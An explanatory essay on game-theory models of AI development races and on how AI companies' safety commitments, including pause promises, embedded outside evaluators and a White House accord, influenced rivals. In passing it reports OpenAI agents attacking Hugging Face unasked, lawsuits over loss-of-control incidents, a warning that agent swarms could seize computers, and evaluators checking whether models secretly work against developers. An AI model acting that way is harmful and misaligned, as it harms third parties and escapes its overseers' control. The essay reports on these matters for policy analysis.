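A slower company has more time to learn about safety before it reaches each level of capability, but it is also exposed to the dangers of each level for longer. With Gan's numbers, the extra learning outweighs the longer exposure, so slowing down reduces the total risk.

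A company's expected payoff is the probability that no company causes a catastrophe, multiplied by a discount for finishing later and by the value of what the company owns at the end. That value is a stake *B*, which every company keeps if there is no catastrophe, plus a prize *Π* multiplied by the company's chance of winning it. Each year that a company finishes ahead of a rival multiplies its odds of beating that rival to the prize by 2.5.

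A company that slows down alone reduces only its own third of the industry's risk and loses some of its chance of winning the prize to its rivals. If all three companies slow together, the whole risk falls and no company's chance of winning changes. Gan measures the benefit of delay by the fall in cumulative hazard, which is the monthly chance of catastrophe added up over the period. Under a common rule designed to maximize their joint payoff, the companies would keep adding months of delay until another month reduced the hazard by only 0.0025. Racing companies refuse to add a month that would reduce it by up to 0.083, 33 times as much.

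Racing companies put 50 per cent of their computing power into capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they put in 0.06 per cent, take 69 months and face a 6 per cent probability of catastrophe.

### When rivals slow down too

If A slows down slightly, each rival's chance *p* of winning the prize rises. This changes what the rival gains from speed in two opposite ways. A month's head start adds an amount proportional to *p*(1 − *p*) to the chance of winning, and this grows as *p* rises towards one half, so speed becomes more useful. But the rival now expects to own more at the end, so the same addition is a smaller fraction of what it would lose in a catastrophe. The proportional gain from speed is a constant multiplied by

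*Πp*(1 − *p*) / (*B* + *Πp*)

The rival slows down if this fraction falls as *p* rises. Differentiating shows that it falls when *Πp*² is greater than *B*(1 − 2*p*). In a level race among *N* companies, *p* is 1/*N*, and the condition becomes

*Π*/*B* > *N*(*N* − 2)

| Number of companies | Rivals slow if the prize is more than | Response to slight restraint if the prize is 3 times the stake |
|---|---|---|
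| **2** | 0 times the stake | The rival slows |
| **3** | 3 times the stake | No change |
| **4** | 8 times the stake | Rivals want to speed up |

With two companies, a month's head start is worth most when the race is level, so any change in the odds makes speed less useful. With four, each company begins with only a 25 per cent chance, and a small improvement makes the prize feel within reach. (In Gan's calibration, four companies would already be racing at the 95 per cent limit and would have no room to speed up.)

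Gan sets the prize at exactly three times the stake, which puts the three-company race on the boundary, so slight restraint by A has no effect on the others. A large cut by A does affect them, because with these numbers the fraction above is highest when *p* is one third. If A almost drops out, each rival's chance rises to nearly one half, and its proportional gain from speed falls by about 9 per cent.

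| A's research share | Rivals' share | Catastrophe probability | Probability if all adopt A's share | Part of the common rule's gain that A achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 50% | 75% | 75% | – |
| **10%** | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| **5%** | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| **0.06%** | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

When A cuts its share from 50 to 0.06 per cent, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. Most of that fall comes from A's own cut, which removes nearly all of A's third of the hazard. If the rivals had stayed at 50 per cent, the probability would still have fallen to about 61 per cent, so their response accounts for only 4 percentage points of the fall.

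A pledge by all three to adopt the low share would not hold without enforcement, since each would gain by speeding up again. But Gan finds that if every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each company's research would add to a risk they all bore equally. They would then choose the same slow pace as under the common rule. In practice, companies publish late and hold some findings back, and foreign rivals can read whatever they do publish.

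The numbers, including the figure of 27 per cent, illustrate one scenario and are not a forecast. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes that racing companies devote half their computing power to research. He then adjusts how sensitive the prize is to speed until the model produces that share. If the prize were half as sensitive, the companies would put only 8 per cent into research and the probability of catastrophe would be 49 per cent. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that give median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent for the risk of catastrophe. If racing at full speed carried a risk below about 12 per cent, the companies would not choose to put half their computing power into research, however sensitive the prize was to speed.

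### Stopping for good

The companies in Gan's model can't change course when they see a rival slow down. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can watch each other. Each advances at the same speed until it decides to stop, and it can't restart. Each company's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The chance of catastrophe depends only on the more advanced company's technology, and the risk disappears once both companies have stopped.

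Suppose a company's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 50 per cent a year, while its rival's progress lowers that profit at a rate of 40 per cent a year. The hazard, meaning the risk of losing everything, is 0.125 a year now and doubles every year. A company racing alone will continue while the hazard is below 0.5, because its profit growth rate is higher than the hazard. It will stop in two years, when the hazard reaches 0.5.

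If A stops today, B carries on for two years and A gives up its position for nothing. But if A stops in two years and B sees it, B stops at once. A can therefore end the danger by stopping then, which it prefers to racing on beside B. B can reason in the same way, so neither goes beyond the two-year point. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument extends to more than two companies, since each one that stops knows the rest will see it and face the same choice.

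This works only if A cannot restart. If A could resume, B might keep racing out of fear that it would. Stopping must also remove the danger. If the most advanced system stayed as dangerous after development ended, a company would decide whether to stop based on how fast the risk was growing, not how high it was. A severe but constant hazard would give it no reason to stop, because stopping wouldn't lower the risk. Raising the hazard by the same amount at every level of technology would even prolong the race, because the companies would have less future profit to protect. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect.

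### When news of a stop travels slowly

Now suppose the hazard is already 1 a year and stays there, so if any company is racing, the chance of catastrophe within a year is 63 per cent. The companies discount future profits at 20 per cent a year. The payoffs, in multiples of a company's current annual profit, are those of a stag hunt.

| What happens | Payoff |
|---|---|
| **Both stop now** | 5.00 |
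| **Both race forever** | 0.91 |
| **One stops and its rival never does** | 0.63 for the one that stops |

If B takes a year on average to notice that A has stopped, B gains ground and the danger continues during that year, but A still gets 2.31 by stopping first, compared with 0.91 if both race. If B took more than about nine years on average to notice, A would get less by stopping first than by racing. Racing forever would then be an equilibrium, although stopping together would be one too.

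Even a short delay in noticing that a rival has stopped gives each company a new reason to want the other to stop first. If the delay averages a year, the company that stops first gets 2.31, while its rival gets 3.53 by racing until it notices. Both may therefore race past the point at which they want the race to end. Fudenberg and Koh show that this overshoot becomes very small when detection is fast, because the second company then has little time to profit.

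### Three zones of trust

So far, each company has known that its rival will stop once it sees a good reason to. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a rival may be of a type that never stops, whatever it sees. "Trust" here means a company's estimate of the probability that its rival is not of that type. With the payoffs above and an average detection delay of two years, there are three zones:

- Below 12 per cent, neither company ever stops, because the other is too unlikely to do the same.
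- Between 12 and 27 per cent, both will stop if each expects the other to stop at the same moment, but neither will stop first. Racing forever is also an equilibrium.
- Above 27 per cent, a company gains by stopping first if its rival would otherwise race until it noticed. Two companies that are both willing to stop may still race forever, but the chance of this falls quickly as trust rises. At a trust of 50 per cent it is at most 14 per cent.

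These thresholds are low because racing is almost fatal in the example. A less dangerous race requires more trust. If the average delay is one year, trust has to reach 16 per cent before the companies will stop at all. With the same delay, cutting the hazard from 1 to 0.6 a year raises that threshold to 31 per cent.

As detection gets faster, cooperation can break down and then return. The next table gives the expected payoff from each plan with trust held at 15 per cent.

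| Average time to notice a stop | Stop at an agreed moment | Race until the rival is seen to stop | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2 years** | 1.28 | 1.21 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| **1 year** | 1.28 | 1.30 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| **6 months** | 1.28 | 1.38 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

The second and third columns assume that a willing rival stops at the agreed moment. With a delay of two years, a company does better to stop at that moment than to wait for proof that its rival has stopped. With a delay of one year, waiting does a company less harm, so both companies wait and neither stops. At six months, cooperation becomes possible again in a different form, because a company that stops first can expect a willing rival to follow soon enough to make this better than racing. Even then, the probability that two willing companies race forever can be as high as 56 per cent.

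In this model, a company that lets its rivals see its work more clearly doesn't necessarily make them more likely to stop with it. A company that plans to stop first should want its rivals to find out as quickly as possible. But if all the companies plan to stop on the same day, moderately better monitoring may encourage each one to wait and see whether the others stop.

### Slowing down with the option to speed up again

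Most companies that slow down can speed up again. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change their speed at any time. A safety line, which represents the progress of safety research and institutions, advances at a fraction *g* of the companies' top speed. There is no danger while both companies stay at or below the line, but if the more advanced company is above it, that company creates a hazard for both. Racing means going at top speed, and pacing means keeping to the line.

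It is easiest to see when pacing pays if the hazard above the line is constant, at *λ*. At top speed, a company's own progress raises its profit at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate *β*. If both race, each company's profit grows at *α* − *β*. If both pace, it grows at only *g*(*α* − *β*), but they avoid the hazard. With a discount rate of *r*, each dollar of current annual profit is worth

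1 / (*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)) if both pace

1 / (*r* + *λ* − (*α* − *β*)) if both race

Pacing pays both companies more when its denominator is smaller, which happens when

*λ* > (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

Joint pacing is better than racing if the hazard exceeds the growth that the companies give up by slowing down together. Suppose *α* is 50 per cent, *β* is 40 per cent, *r* is 20 per cent, and safety advances at half the top speed. Joint pacing is better if the hazard is above 5 per cent a year. At a hazard of 15 per cent, pacing is worth 6.67 to each company and racing is worth 4.

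Even when pacing is better for both companies, each may still race. A company that slows down alone gives up more growth than one that slows down with its rival, because the rival's progress keeps reducing its profit at the full rate. Slowing alone means losing growth of (1 − *g*)*α*, or 25 per cent a year in the example. Always racing therefore remains an equilibrium for both companies unless the hazard exceeds 25 per cent.

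| Hazard above the safety line | Better for both companies | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| **Below 5% a year** | Racing | Racing only |
| **5% to 25%** | Pacing | Either racing or pacing |
| **Above 25%** | Pacing | Pacing, but not racing in all circumstances |

Pacing becomes an equilibrium at the same threshold, 5 per cent, at which it becomes better for both companies than racing. Each company can always get at least the joint-racing payoff by racing, because its rival can't do more than race too, so it would leave any pacing arrangement that gave it less. Above 5 per cent, neither company has that reason to leave, but both may still be stuck in the racing equilibrium.

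A slightly faster company might slow down first to try to get its rival to stop racing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a company with a small lead gets 0.345 times its initial profit by racing. If it keeps to the safety line until its rival catches up, then resumes racing because the rival won't slow down, it gets 0.340. If the rival joins it in pacing, the same formulas imply about 0.370. On those figures, the company should try if it thinks the rival is more than about 17 per cent likely to join. A failed attempt loses little because the lead is small and the company can start racing again. But the attempt succeeds only if the leader lets its rival catch up, which a company with a large lead may be unwilling to do.

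This doesn't work from every starting point. If the companies are already far above the safety line, waiting for safety to catch up means a long period of danger and lost growth. They may therefore race even where they could have sustained pacing if they had started at the line.

### What a company can secure by pausing alone

A company that pauses has some protection even without a promise from its rival. Suppose A pauses and B takes the lead. B also wants to avoid a catastrophe, and it can keep to the safety line for a while before racing. B will therefore reject any future worth less to it than doing that. This limits how much danger B will accept, which also limits the danger to A.

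Fudenberg and Koh apply this argument repeatedly, working backwards in time. They start with the payoff each company can guarantee itself by racing from a later date. A company that pauses before then can count on its rival's caution and guarantee itself somewhat more. At a still earlier date, the other company can build on that larger guarantee. This establishes a minimum payoff for both companies in every equilibrium, which in turn limits the probability of catastrophe by any given date.

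The limit on risk applies when safety advances at more than half the top speed and companies discount the future at a rate above *α*. The worked example above meets neither condition. The limit guarantees only that the rival won't be completely reckless, so the rival may not stop. If the hazard is low and the companies are impatient enough, Fudenberg and Koh prove that both race forever in every equilibrium.

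### Capabilities that rivals cannot see

AI companies use some of their most capable AI systems internally before they release them. In another version of the formal model, each company sees its rival's progress only after a fixed delay, when the rival deploys what it has built. A company that has promised to pace can therefore race in secret and build a lead. Its rival starts racing when it finds out, but by then the lead is permanent.

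With the numbers above and a hazard of 15 per cent, pacing holds for delays of up to about 3.6 years. At a hazard of 6 per cent, where pacing is only slightly better than racing, it holds only for delays of up to about four months. Above 25 per cent, pacing can hold at any delay, because a company would keep to the safety line even if its rival raced. In this version of the model, it is also an equilibrium at every delay for both companies to race, so openness makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

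Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the delay by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator working inside the company. In their model, unlike in *Racing to Ruin*, a shorter delay never makes cooperation harder. Each company is sure that its rival will respond to what it sees, and faster detection mainly makes the response to cheating come sooner.

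A delay that is short enough at first may become too long. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. The follower gets about four fifths of its initial progress by learning from the leader, so it needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has halted. If both pause but keep adding computing power, a country that cheats later can advance faster than one that cheats early. After two years, the follower would need less than six months to catch up in secret. In Gan's example, they can sustain a voluntary agreement for only about 19 months unless they make monitoring cheaper or do more safety research together.

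### A race between human players

None of these models tests whether people would behave as the theory predicts. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants online and told each to run a company competing with one other to develop a new technology. In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. Safe development moved a player forward one step, and unsafe development moved a player forward one and a half.

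A player earned 1 point for a safe round if the rival was also safe, and 0.6 if the rival was unsafe. Unsafe rounds earned 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 per cent chance of ending it. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, or 50 in a tie. But a winner who had chosen unsafe development might suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

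The analysis covers 338 participants. The researchers predicted before the experiment that players would choose unsafe development less often at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, and that players' general attitude to risk would help explain their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10 per cent group later.

The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players responded to their rivals. When the race was level and a player had just chosen safely, the odds of an unsafe choice were 80 to 90 per cent higher if the rival had just chosen unsafely than if the rival had chosen safely. Players whose first choice was unsafe were also more likely to make unsafe choices later.

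The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were further ahead were less likely to turn unsafe after a round in which both players had been safe, but this result was barely statistically significant in one of the two main versions of the analysis and not significant in the other. The pattern tended to reverse after a player's own unsafe choice. All these analyses were exploratory, meaning the researchers chose them after seeing the first results. They also show only associations, so they don't prove that one player's safe choice caused the other's.

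The rules may also explain part of the unsafe behaviour. Against a rival who was always safe, one unsafe round in nine was enough to win the whole prize, and even in the 60 per cent group it carried a setback risk of less than 7 per cent. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment leaves out the shared catastrophe that gives companies in the other models a reason to stop when a rival does. Players also couldn't commit themselves in advance, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of a first mover's promise. It does suggest that people in a race copy a rival's recent behaviour, as many followers did in the experiments on leading by example.

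Since 2020, Han and colleagues have published evolutionary models of AI races to study how incentives and regulation affect unsafe development. In these models, higher-earning strategies spread through a population by imitation. Fernández Domingos and Han add strategies that copy a rival's last move, which many earlier models left out. At a maximum risk of 10 per cent, always developing unsafely does best. At 60 per cent, the most successful strategy begins unsafely and then copies the rival, and at 90 per cent it begins safely and then copies. In this model, strategies that begin safely survive only when unsafe development is very risky for the developer itself.

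### Why the models disagree

The three theoretical models differ most on whether companies can respond to restraint.

| | Gan's three-company model | *Racing to Ruin* | *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Can a company react to its rival later?** | No, it chooses one speed at the start | Yes, by stopping for good | Yes, by changing speed at any time |
| **Whose development creates the danger?** | Every company's | The most advanced company's | The most advanced company's, above the safety line |
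| **What can one company achieve alone?** | It removes its own part of the risk | It ends the race if the risk is high and its rival sees the stop in time | It may start joint pacing, but the rival may go on racing |

The companies in Gan's model respond to A's restraint only because it changes their odds of winning the prize. They can't reward A by slowing down in return, or punish one another by speeding up. Their weak response is therefore not evidence that companies that watch each other closely would respond as weakly. But Fudenberg and Koh assume much of what makes cooperation possible, including two evenly matched companies that understand the danger and will eventually see what the other has done.

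The assumption about whose development is dangerous has the opposite effect. In Gan's model, A makes the world safer by slowing down even if nobody follows. In the other two models, the safety of two equally advanced companies depends only on the faster one (a weakest-link rule), so the danger stays the same if A stops and B doesn't. A company deciding whether to slow down alone should therefore ask whether each additional advanced developer adds much risk, or whether nearly all of the risk comes from the one furthest ahead.

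The number of companies matters in both kinds of model. In Gan's model, rivals are less likely to respond to slight restraint by slowing down when there are more companies. If only the leader creates the danger, having more companies also makes trust harder, because the danger continues if even one company never stops. If A has four rivals and thinks each is 80 per cent likely to stop, independently of the others, the chance that all four will stop is 41 per cent.

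## What AI companies' commitments have done to their rivals

No leading AI company has permanently stopped development to see whether its rivals would follow, so Fudenberg and Koh's predictions have had no real-world test. Companies have instead promised to stop under certain conditions, let outside evaluators into their offices and called on the industry to slow down. To judge whether such a step influenced rivals, one has to ask what the company gave up, whether outsiders could verify the step, who matched it and when, and what else could explain the match.

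### The first promise to stop

In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a Responsible Scaling Policy. In it, the company committed to testing its models for dangerous capabilities and adding stricter safeguards at each higher level of danger. If it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development and release. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the first framework of its kind from an AI company.

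The promise required little of Anthropic until May 2025, when the company could no longer rule out that a new model, Claude Opus 4, might help a novice make a biological weapon. It released the model with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. Its engineers had built classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Many parts of the company then had to help fit them into products, keep them cheap to run and decide which customers could have exemptions. Anthropic (2026) later called the cost reasonable. The company never had to stop, which would have been the most expensive part of the promise.

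The policy was public, but outsiders could not easily tell whether Anthropic was following it, because the company ran the tests, judged the results and could rewrite the policy. In 2023 it had promised to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that when Claude Opus 4 came out, the policy still lacked the promised detailed warning tests for ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked.

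### Which rivals promised the same

According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed since 2023. But a company can publish a framework without promising to stop. The table compares the first versions from three large rivals with Anthropic's.

| | If safeguards fall short | Exceptions in the first version |
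|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, September 2023** | It pauses development and release | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe |
| **OpenAI, December 2023** | It does not release a model above "medium" risk, or go on developing one above "high" | None |
| **Google DeepMind, May 2024** | It puts development or release on hold, or takes other precautions | It can choose the other precautions |
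| **Meta, February 2025** | It stops developing a model at "critical" risk and does not release one at "high" | "Critical" covers only models that would uniquely enable a catastrophe |

OpenAI's first framework was the closest match to Anthropic's and, as written, was firmer. Meta also accepted a duty to stop, but a model no more dangerous than one already on the market might never trigger it. Google DeepMind could satisfy its framework without stopping. None of the four companies let an outsider enforce its promise, and each could change its rules.

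Between October 2024 and April 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all made their unilateral commitments conditional on what rivals did. Anthropic moved first, widening an exception in its policy so that it might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In February Google DeepMind said that its adoption of safeguards might depend on whether others adopted them. In April OpenAI said that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection. Rivals may have copied Anthropic's exception as they had copied its policy, or all three companies may have reacted to fiercer competition.

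Anthropic probably gave its rivals a template for their safety frameworks, but government deadlines can explain part of why they originally matched its commitment. Britain asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and OpenAI announced the week before the summit that it was writing its framework. Google DeepMind published its own days before a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024. At that summit, 16 companies, including Meta, promised to publish frameworks and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had also been promoting such frameworks to several companies since 2023.

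### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy, dropping its promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. It kept its existing safeguards, including those for ASL-3, as unilateral commitments. Stronger safeguards, such as protecting models from theft by hostile states, became recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic will adopt if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. It also promised to report on its models' risks every three to six months and to publish a list of nonbinding safety goals.

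According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic mainly argues that the risk of catastrophe depends on what all the leading developers do. If Anthropic paused development to build safeguards and the others did not, less careful companies would take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic adds that one company may be unable to put some safeguards in place alone. It cites a judgment by the research organization RAND that no company can yet meet the highest of RAND's security standards, and that meeting it will probably require help from national security agencies.

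The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to conclude that a model fell just short of the higher thresholds. If it declared that the model had reached one, it would have to pay for very expensive safeguards or pause. The tests were rarely conclusive, so the company had plenty of room to reach the conclusion that suited it.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, had felt this pressure while advising on the old policy, although he doesn't think it led Anthropic to any unreasonable decisions. He expected that protecting models from state-backed hackers would require pausing for perhaps several years, and Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well need that protection within two years. Staff had worked hard towards ASL-3 because they could see how to reach it. With ASL-4, they could either pursue unlikely breakthroughs or make small improvements and hope that the deadline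 never came.

Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would have alarmed anyone. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, it could no longer show that the risk from biological weapons was low. More than nine months later, despite a large controlled trial, it still had no convincing evidence that the risk was high. A company that stopped on such inconclusive evidence might seem to be raising a false alarm, and governments might take its next warning less seriously.

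Karnofsky also rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, because he thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat any pause as a chance to catch up. If such a company preferred racing even to a joint pause, a first mover could not persuade it to pause by proving its own sincerity. Karnofsky does not rule out pausing alone to raise the alarm, but he objects to promising to do so before anyone knows what the evidence and the politics will look like.

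### What the promise was worth

Critics of version 3.0 say that people relied on the old promise. Some say Anthropic employees described the policy to them as a firm commitment, and others say people chose where to work partly because of it. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic gave too strong an impression, although he says he has seen few specific accounts of who promised what. If the critics are right, withdrawing the promise did harm even though Anthropic never had to pause. Employees, customers and rivals now have reason to discount the company's future promises.

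The loss is smaller if the promise was already weak. By Schelling's standard, an actor has not bound itself if it can rewrite the terms with little penalty. Breaking the old policy would have embarrassed Anthropic and might have drawn in regulators, but the company could have avoided much of the embarrassment by invoking its exception. Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic unlikely to pause.

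They nevertheless reacted negatively to version 3.0 at first, mainly because they think it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They became more favourable after studying the new reports and goals, and concluded that honesty about constraints was better than a promise nobody would keep. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without being as transparent. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind had less to withdraw by then, since both had made their frameworks conditional the year before.

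Other critics think a real pause could have led governments to act even if no rival had joined it. Karnofsky treats a lack of political will mostly as a fact that companies must work around, whereas these critics argue that a leading company can help create that will. A pause would also have been a better signal than a report because, as in Hermalin's model of leadership, a company that did not believe its own warning would have found pausing much less attractive. Williams and Freund agree that a pause might have spurred action, and that a report admitting unacceptable risk while justifying a release would not have the same effect.

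This argument can't be settled because nobody tried the pause, and later events partly support each side. By September 2026 the heads of several AI companies were publicly supporting a slower pace, so political conditions were less fixed than Anthropic had assumed in February. But those conditions changed because of an accident, not because a careful company had made a sacrifice.

Version 3.0 contains one promise that could help a rival that moves first. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses more effective safeguards, it will make a significant effort to match them, provided the cost is similar. Williams and Freund would like other companies to make the same promise. Even if all of them did, one company would still have to go first, and the cost condition would let each company decide when to follow.

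### Evaluators inside the companies

The accident took place in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave this as one reason for slowing down, and warned that a more capable swarm might take control of computers across the internet within six to 12 months. His other reason was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors.

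Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators "employee-like access", that democratic countries coordinate limits on the pace of development, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators immediately, regardless of what its rivals did. The evaluators would check whether the company was following its own safety rules, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and thought promises about pace could not be verified without them.

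OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would do the same. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he called evaluators with employee-like access a good idea. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he said pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI in recent weeks, so the company may already have been considering something similar. But he made his pledge within hours of Amodei's and used the same unusual phrase. Among the cases since 2023, this is the clearest sign of one AI company's promise leading another to make the same promise.

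The companies then had to decide what access to give. Both worried about trade secrets and sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun receiving the promised access. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations.

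| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluators** | Six METR employees | Teams from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| **Access** | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Whatever OpenAI agrees that each assessment needs |
| **Limits** | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No internal Slack messages, and limited contact with employees |
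| **Publication** | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public | OpenAI can redact confidential information |

Only METR has this level of access at Anthropic. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI's arrangements will still produce useful evidence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says that METR will examine the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models might secretly work against their developers. OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only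 if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

This falls well short of what an employee could see. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organizations seem free to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, said the company wanted to retreat quietly from Altman's promise. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

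ITPro points to other reasons for OpenAI to act in November. California had just sued the company, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and OpenAI had signed a White House accord that called for independent assessments. Both came after Altman's promise in September, so they cannot explain it, but they may explain much of what OpenAI finally did. Mowshowitz notes that the company presented its programme as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's earlier and stronger pledge.

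Anthropic's example therefore led OpenAI to make a promise quickly and to carry out part of it two months later. Even this partial match could matter, because METR now works inside both companies. If they ever agree to slow down together, they will already share an evaluator that knows how each works, much like the common auditor Alaga and Schuett favoured. METR would need more access at OpenAI to do that job, and both companies can still choose who inspects them.

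### Why a rival might copy

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains how he expects one company's good practice to spread without an agreement. Many people have joined Anthropic because of some practice it was known for. He asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect.

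If he is right, a rival copies because it would otherwise lose skilled people. That loss resembles the external penalties in Nordhaus's climate clubs, except that job candidates impose it rather than governments. This pressure should work best for practices that candidates can see and that burden a company less than losing those candidates would. A list of safety goals qualifies, but a long pause does not, because an ambitious engineer might prefer a company that was still building.

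The evidence for this mechanism comes mainly from Amodei, who has an obvious interest in it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz likes the practice but suggests that some candidates may praise Anthropic's safety work just to show that they fit in. If so, rivals would overestimate how much that work matters to recruits.

Mowshowitz's more serious objection is that by staying ahead so that rivals will copy its safeguards, Anthropic also gives them a reason to build more powerful models faster. Amodei admits that a company does more to raise its rivals' standards when it leads the industry, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. The trade-off may be reasonable if the copied safeguards are good enough, but Mowshowitz thinks they are badly inadequate. He also points out that a company can set an example from second place.

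A leader's call for restraint can also look self-serving. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that when Amodei proposed slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. If everyone slowed equally, Anthropic would keep its lead. A rival could therefore believe that Amodei was sincere about the danger and still refuse because the terms favored Anthropic. Admitting evaluators is less open to this suspicion because it exposes the leader's secrets and does not hold rivals back.

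### Who slowed down

Amodei's rivals endorsed a slower pace more readily than they committed to one. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, and that the large companies were still investing heavily in more capable systems.

Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. That would protect people from misuse of a released model, but it would do little about the dangers that worried Amodei most, because companies could keep using AI to build more powerful AI internally, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without any public release. Rivals would also find it harder to see one another's progress, which makes cooperation more difficult, according to *Cooperating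 Against Catastrophe*.

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training in 2026 after incidents involving their own models. These pauses count a little against Karnofsky's view that no leading company would slow down significantly by itself. They are poor evidence that rivals follow one another, because a company that has just lost control of its agents has reason to pause regardless of what its rivals do. Better evidence would be a company pausing soon after a rival did, with no incident of its own and no new rule to explain the pause.

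The American and Chinese governments gave the companies little encouragement. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that whoever wins at AI wins overall. The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China and protect American dominance. Amodei had combined his call for restraint with support for limits on chip sales to China, so Chinese companies had little reason to read that call as an offer.

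### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. None of these measures restricts how fast a company may develop its models.

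Companies that had not matched Anthropic's pledge also joined the accord. Meta, for example, had not promised to admit embedded evaluators, but it accepted outside audits. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said at the White House that the companies had agreed to several layers of auditing and controls, and stressed the need for public confidence in the technology. That need gave Meta a reason to sign that had little to do with Anthropic. The president, who could propose binding rules, had also invited Meta to sign, and the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

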